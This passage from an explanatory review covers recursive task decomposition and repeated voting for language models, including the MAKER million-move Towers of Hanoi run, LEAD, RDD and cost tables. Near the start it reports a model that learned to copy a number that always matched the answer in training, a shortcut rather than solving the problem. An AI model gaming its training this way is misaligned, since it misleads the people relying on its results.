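| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The model with access to everything could use shortcuts. In one test, a number from an earlier step always matched the final answer during training. When this link was broken, it copied the number 93% of the time and got 7% of the answers right. The recursive model, which had no access to the number, got 87% right. Its accuracy fell on the longest solutions partly because some of the subproblems were longer than any in training.

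If this holds for larger models, developers could train on small trees and run bigger ones, so training compute wouldn't have to grow with the tree, though the compute needed to run it still would. The earlier paper on recursive models has a similar result on logic puzzles, where a model has to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false in a way that satisfies all the conditions. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to try one value for a variable, pass the simplified puzzle to a new call, and try the other value if that failed. It got 98% of easy puzzles and 95% of medium ones right. On hard puzzles, which it hadn't trained on, it got 64% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Each added variable can double the number of calls, unless the model notices contradictions early.

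*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train agents that delegate to copies of themselves. The trained agents could handle much harder tasks than those in training, using up to ten levels of delegation. When subtasks could run in parallel, these agents finished up to 2.5 times as fast as a single agent, but that doesn't show whether they used fewer tokens in total.

A reward for the final answer gives little information about which subtasks went well. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) therefore trains the same model to judge subtasks as well as solve them. An untrained model's judgments were of little use as rewards. Learning to judge subtasks also made the model better at solving them.

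### Predicting difficulty before splitting

A system could save work by estimating how hard a problem is before deciding whether to split it. Qasim, Zhang and Rehman (2026), in *Complexity Agnostic Recursive Decomposition of Thoughts*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to predict 30 features of a mathematics problem, such as the number of steps it needs. The system combines several of these features into a score from 0 to 10. If the score is below 3, a second model answers directly. Otherwise it splits the problem into the predicted number of steps and makes between one and ten attempts at each, depending on how hard the step looks.

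The reported token savings are 1.88 to 2.40 times on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1.71 to 5.74 times on the harder MATH-500. These ranges combine comparisons with several methods. Across both sets, the savings were 2.0 to 6.1 times when compared only with a method that always splits problems in the same way, and accuracy was 1 to 2 percentage points higher. But for one model on GSM8K, a plain request to reason step by step used fewer tokens (816 versus 921) and was less accurate (85.1% versus 89.2%).

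The savings came mostly from easy problems:

| GSM8K problems by predicted difficulty | Tokens, fixed splitting | Tokens, with prediction | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 1,978 | 367 | 81% |
| Second quarter | 1,982 | 712 | 64% |
| Third quarter | 1,995 | 1,089 | 45% |
| Hardest quarter | 2,003 | 1,897 | 5% |

These figures are only approximate, since the four quarters average 1,016 tokens with prediction, while Qasim and colleagues give an overall average of 921.

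Asking a model to judge difficulty worked much worse than using the trained predictor. Accuracy fell to between 76% and 80%, and the number of tokens used rose to between 1,287 and 1,623, partly because the model split simple problems too often. The estimated number of steps was the most useful feature. Without it, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 78.4% and token use rose by 83%.

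## Million-step tasks and repeated voting

If every call in a long task has to be right, the number of calls needed depends on the error rate as well as the task's length. If each call succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, a task of s steps succeeds with probability p^s. At p = 0.99, that is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. Someone who could recognize a correct result and start over after every failure would need about three attempts on average to complete the 100-step task. The 1,000-step task would take about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million calls.

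The research group EleutherAI ran into this problem in an early test of factored cognition with GPT-3. The model had to evaluate functions defined in terms of each other, so that each function used the one below it twice. It worked out which values it needed, computed them separately and combined them:

| Levels | Function evaluations | Accuracy, factored | Accuracy, direct | Evaluations per correct answer, factored |
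|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22.0% | 2.8% | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.7% | 0.6% | 53 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.9% | 0% | 778 |

Splitting the problem helped at every level, but the work per correct answer grew about 170-fold while the tree grew sevenfold. On multiple-choice word problems, single steps were already too hard for GPT-3. It scored 22% when given worked examples with intermediate steps, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

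### Why the number of votes grows with the logarithm of s

A system can repeat each step, rather than the whole task, and take a vote, much as Ought combined several human judgments. One rule is to keep repeating the step until one answer has k more votes than any other.

Suppose only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and swap every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair, so the odds that the right answer wins are

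(p / (1 − p))^k to 1

At p = 0.99, a single call has odds of 99 to 1. A lead of two votes raises them to 9,801 to 1, and a lead of three to about 970,000 to 1. The error rate falls exponentially with k. If the whole task may fail with probability δ, each step may fail with probability of about δ/s, which requires

k ≥ ln(s/δ) / ln(p / (1 − p))

The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of s. Each call moves the lead toward the right answer by 2p − 1 votes on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) calls, and the total number of calls grows as s log s. For a 95% chance of completing the whole task:

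| Success per call | Lead needed, 1,000 steps | Lead needed, 1 million steps | Lead needed, 1 billion steps | Calls per step, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 60% | 25 | 42 | 59 | 210 |

The result depends on two assumptions. Repeated calls must make independent errors, and the right answer must be likelier than any single wrong one.

Voting also works best when each call performs few steps. If a call performs 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy each, nearly every vote contains a mistake. By the same reasoning, a million-step task would cost about 17,000 times as much with 1,000 steps per call as with one.

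### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading models had to give the whole solution at once, and their success rate dropped to zero after five or six disks. The paper's system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

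Each call made one move. The prompt gave the rules, the current position, the previous move and a simple strategy: move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model returned its move and the new position, which went into the next prompt. MAKER collected votes until one answer led by three votes. It discarded responses that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were more likely to be wrong.

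The model, gpt-4.1-mini, got 0.22% of moves wrong in a preliminary test. At that rate, one pass through the puzzle would contain about 2,300 wrong moves. Requiring a lead of two votes would still leave about five wrong moves, while requiring a lead of three gives a 99% chance of none.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* also projects what the puzzle would cost with other models, using prices from October 2025 and aiming for a 95% chance of success. The numbers of calls below follow from its formula:

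| Model | Error rate per move | Lead needed | Calls | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | 6.8 million | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | 3.2 million | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | 3.2 million | $9,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.7% | 6 | 7.1 million | $14,600 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | 106 million | $41,900 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | 20 million | $71,200 |

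The price per token is a poor guide to these totals. gpt-4.1-nano cost a quarter as much per token as gpt-4.1-mini but would have needed over 30 times as many calls. Another small model, Llama 3.2 3B, got every test move wrong, so no number of votes would have helped.

Longer puzzles need more moves and also more votes per move, but these grow at very different rates. At gpt-4.1-mini's error rate:

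| Disks | Moves | Lead needed | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 2 | 2,055 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 3 | 3.2 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 4 | 4.3 billion |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 8 | 1.5 × 10^20 |

Each added disk doubles the number of moves, while going from 10 disks to 64 only quadruples the calls per move. At the projected price per call, 30 disks would cost almost $5 million. Nearly all of that increase comes from the length of the solution, which would be the same for any method that writes out every move.

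Elapsed time grows with the number of moves too. The votes on one move can run in parallel, but the moves must run in order because each starts from the position left by the previous one. At five seconds per move, the 20-disk puzzle would take 61 days.

The puzzle leaves out much of what makes factored cognition difficult. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and all the steps were of the same kind. Cognizant, the company behind MAKER, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan" in its announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). A short program could have listed the moves at almost no cost, though Meyerson and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could carry out so many steps.

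Voting also corrected the errors easily. In two preliminary runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. This is weak evidence that the errors were independent, because independent errors at this rate would coincide in only about one such test in 20. In the full run, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would explain, although discarding suspicious responses reduced the number of such cases. One move needed 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason.

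### Steps that voting can't fix

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n checkers have to swap places along a line. The solution takes only (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. Again the prompt included a strategy, and each call made one move. Most moves were easy, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time, usually because they miscounted a long row of checkers of the same color.

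On such a move, more votes make the result worse. If the same wrong answer comes up 60% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three selects the wrong answer 77% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten raises that to 98%. Success therefore depended less on the length of the puzzle than on whether it contained such a move. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 100% of attempts at n = 14, none at n = 15, 96% at n = 16 and none at n = 17.

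LEAD, their alternative, gives the model more context when votes disagree. The model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. The system discards plans that contradict moves it has already made, then takes a vote among the remaining plans on the current move. This can help because the model may be more likely to get a hard move right if it starts planning earlier. At n = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

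| o4-mini | n = 11 | n = 12 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 143 | 168 | 195 |
| Success, one call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Success, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| Success, LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |
| Tokens, with voting | 1.0 million | 1.3 million | 1.5 million |
| Tokens, LEAD | 3.8 million | 5.6 million | 7.0 million |

If somebody can check the final position and start over, plain voting still uses fewer tokens at n = 12, about 8 million per success compared with 10 million for LEAD. At n = 13, plain voting never succeeds. At n = 17, GPT-5.2's votes in LEAD were often unanimous for a wrong move, so Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the first round to 70 votes per move. This raised token use to 43.5 million, or about 135,000 per move.

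These results complicate the case for making steps as small as possible. A smaller step is easier to repeat and compare, but it can leave out context the model needs to notice a mistake. The hard moves differed from model to model, so using a mixture of models might prevent some of the errors.

Voting doesn't always help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that repeated voting by small models made results worse on most problems in a set of difficult science questions.

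*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlated votes are worth. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of N votes, they count as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6, and even an unlimited number count as only 3.3. Likewise, *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) concludes that additional votes stop helping once most of the remaining failures are ones that all the votes share. It is then better to let one model think for longer, provided this leaves a lower error rate than the shared failures do.

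For long tasks, even very rare shared errors matter. If the model favors a wrong answer on one step in a million, a task of a million steps succeeds at most 37% of the time, however many votes each step gets. A 95% chance of success requires fewer than one such step in about 20 million. MAKER's run suggests that gpt-4.1-mini favors a wrong answer on very few steps of the Towers of Hanoi, but a new task may have more.

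In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) applied voting to less regular work, including financial documents, customer support and contracts. They report reliability 14,700 times that of a single agent at a fifth of the cost. That factor is the ratio between an error rate of 5% and the industrial standard of 3.4 errors per million. To confirm such a low rate directly, they would have had to check around a million actions. Their theory also assumes that errors are independent and that agents rarely agree on the same wrong answer. Mixing models from different companies should help, but the legal questions show that it may not be enough.

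### When the model has to find the steps

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version of MAKER that finds its own decomposition. Agents propose ways to split a problem in two, and other agents vote on the proposals. The system uses the same process of proposals and votes to combine the answers. GPT-4.1-mini reached perfect accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers when given enough votes, and it reached 95% on six-digit numbers.

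This takes many more calls than following a given plan. Suppose the system builds a full binary tree of depth 5, collects five candidates for each decision and needs three votes to choose one. Each decision then takes at least eight calls. The 31 upper nodes take at least 16 calls each, eight to split the problem and eight to combine the answers, and the 32 bottom nodes take at least eight each. One multiplication therefore takes at least 752 calls.

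*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) measures how the cost grows with difficulty when a model chooses how to split the task. Its method, RDD, can also mark one subtask as depending on the answer to another. The paper compares RDD with running chain-of-thought prompting several times and taking a vote on the answers. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Both methods used Llama 3 70B.

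In one task, the model had to pick out a given letter from each word in a list and join the letters together. These are the results for 100 problems at each of six lengths, with only general examples in the prompt:

| Words in list | Calls per problem, voting | Calls per problem, RDD | Output tokens per problem, voting | Output tokens per problem, RDD | Total hours, voting | Total hours, RDD | Accuracy, RDD |
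|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4 | 1,359 | 264 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 93% |
| 10 | 25 | 4 | 2,001 | 320 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 85% |
| 20 | 25 | 10 | 3,320 | 901 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| 50 | 27 | 17 | 8,110 | 1,714 | 15.0 | 3.5 | 42% |
| 70 | 22 | 26 | 8,438 | 2,416 | 15.1 | 5.3 | 28% |
| 90 | 22 | 26 | 11,282 | 2,901 | 21.3 | 5.8 | 11% |

RDD took about a quarter as long as voting at most list lengths, and it became more accurate than voting somewhere between 10 and 20 words. It saved less on input tokens, using 2.9 million for the longest lists compared with voting's 3.6 million. A single chain of thought would have been faster than voting over repeated ones, so these savings don't mean that splitting takes less time or fewer tokens than one attempt.

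The number of output tokens needed to run the tree grew roughly in proportion to the length of the list. But the number needed per correct answer grew much faster, from about 280 at 5 words to 26,000 at 90, a 93-fold increase for a list 18 times as long. The model split the lists correctly every time, but at 90 words it got only 90% of the small problems and 81% of the merges right.

RDD took no votes on individual steps. If every step were right 81% of the time and errors were independent, requiring a five-vote lead at each step would raise the chance of a correct answer to about 98% and take about 200 calls per problem. That is slightly fewer than the 230 calls RDD already uses per correct answer at 90words, and nobody would have to identify the correct answers afterward. But merging involves copying long lists, so its errors could be as hard to correct by voting as those in Checkers Jumping.

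On the other task, the model replaced each word in a list with its length and then reversed the list. RDD used about nine calls per problem whether the list had 5 words or 20, probably because it split the task into these two operations instead of splitting the list. At 20 words, RDD took 3.0 hours for 100 problems, compared with 6.3 for voting. RDD overtook voting in accuracy somewhere between 5 and 7 words.

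Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also prove that decomposition without error correction can improve accuracy only if the model is more likely to split a problem and merge the answers correctly than to solve the problem directly. This explains why decomposition didn't improve accuracy on short lists, and it fits the poor results that some models had with recursive calls on tasks they could already do in a single call.

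### What a million calls cost

The projected cost of the 20-disk puzzle works out to about $1,100 per million calls for gpt-4.1-mini and $250 for gpt-oss-20B. Each call used roughly 600 input tokens with either model, plus about 540 output tokens with gpt-4.1-mini or 1,100 with gpt-oss-20B.

These are late-2025 prices. At the 2026 rates in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, a million calls with 600 input tokens each would cost about $460 with gpt-5.4-mini and $120 with gpt-5.4-nano, excluding output. So a million short calls probably still cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.

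The next table shows the deepest full tree that fits within each budget at the gpt-4.1-mini price, with either one call per workspace or enough votes for a 95% chance that every workspace is right. The voting columns assume the 0.22% error rate from the Towers of Hanoi, which is optimistic for most tasks.

| Calls | Cost | Depth, b = 2 | Depth, b = 6 | Depth with voting, b = 2 | Depth with voting, b = 6 |
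|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1,100 | 18 | 7 | 17 | 6 |
| 1 billion | $1.1 million | 28 | 11 | 26 | 10 |

When errors are this rare and independent, voting reduces the depth a given budget can reach by only one or two levels. Multiplying the budget by a thousand adds ten levels if each workspace creates two subtasks, but only four if each creates six.
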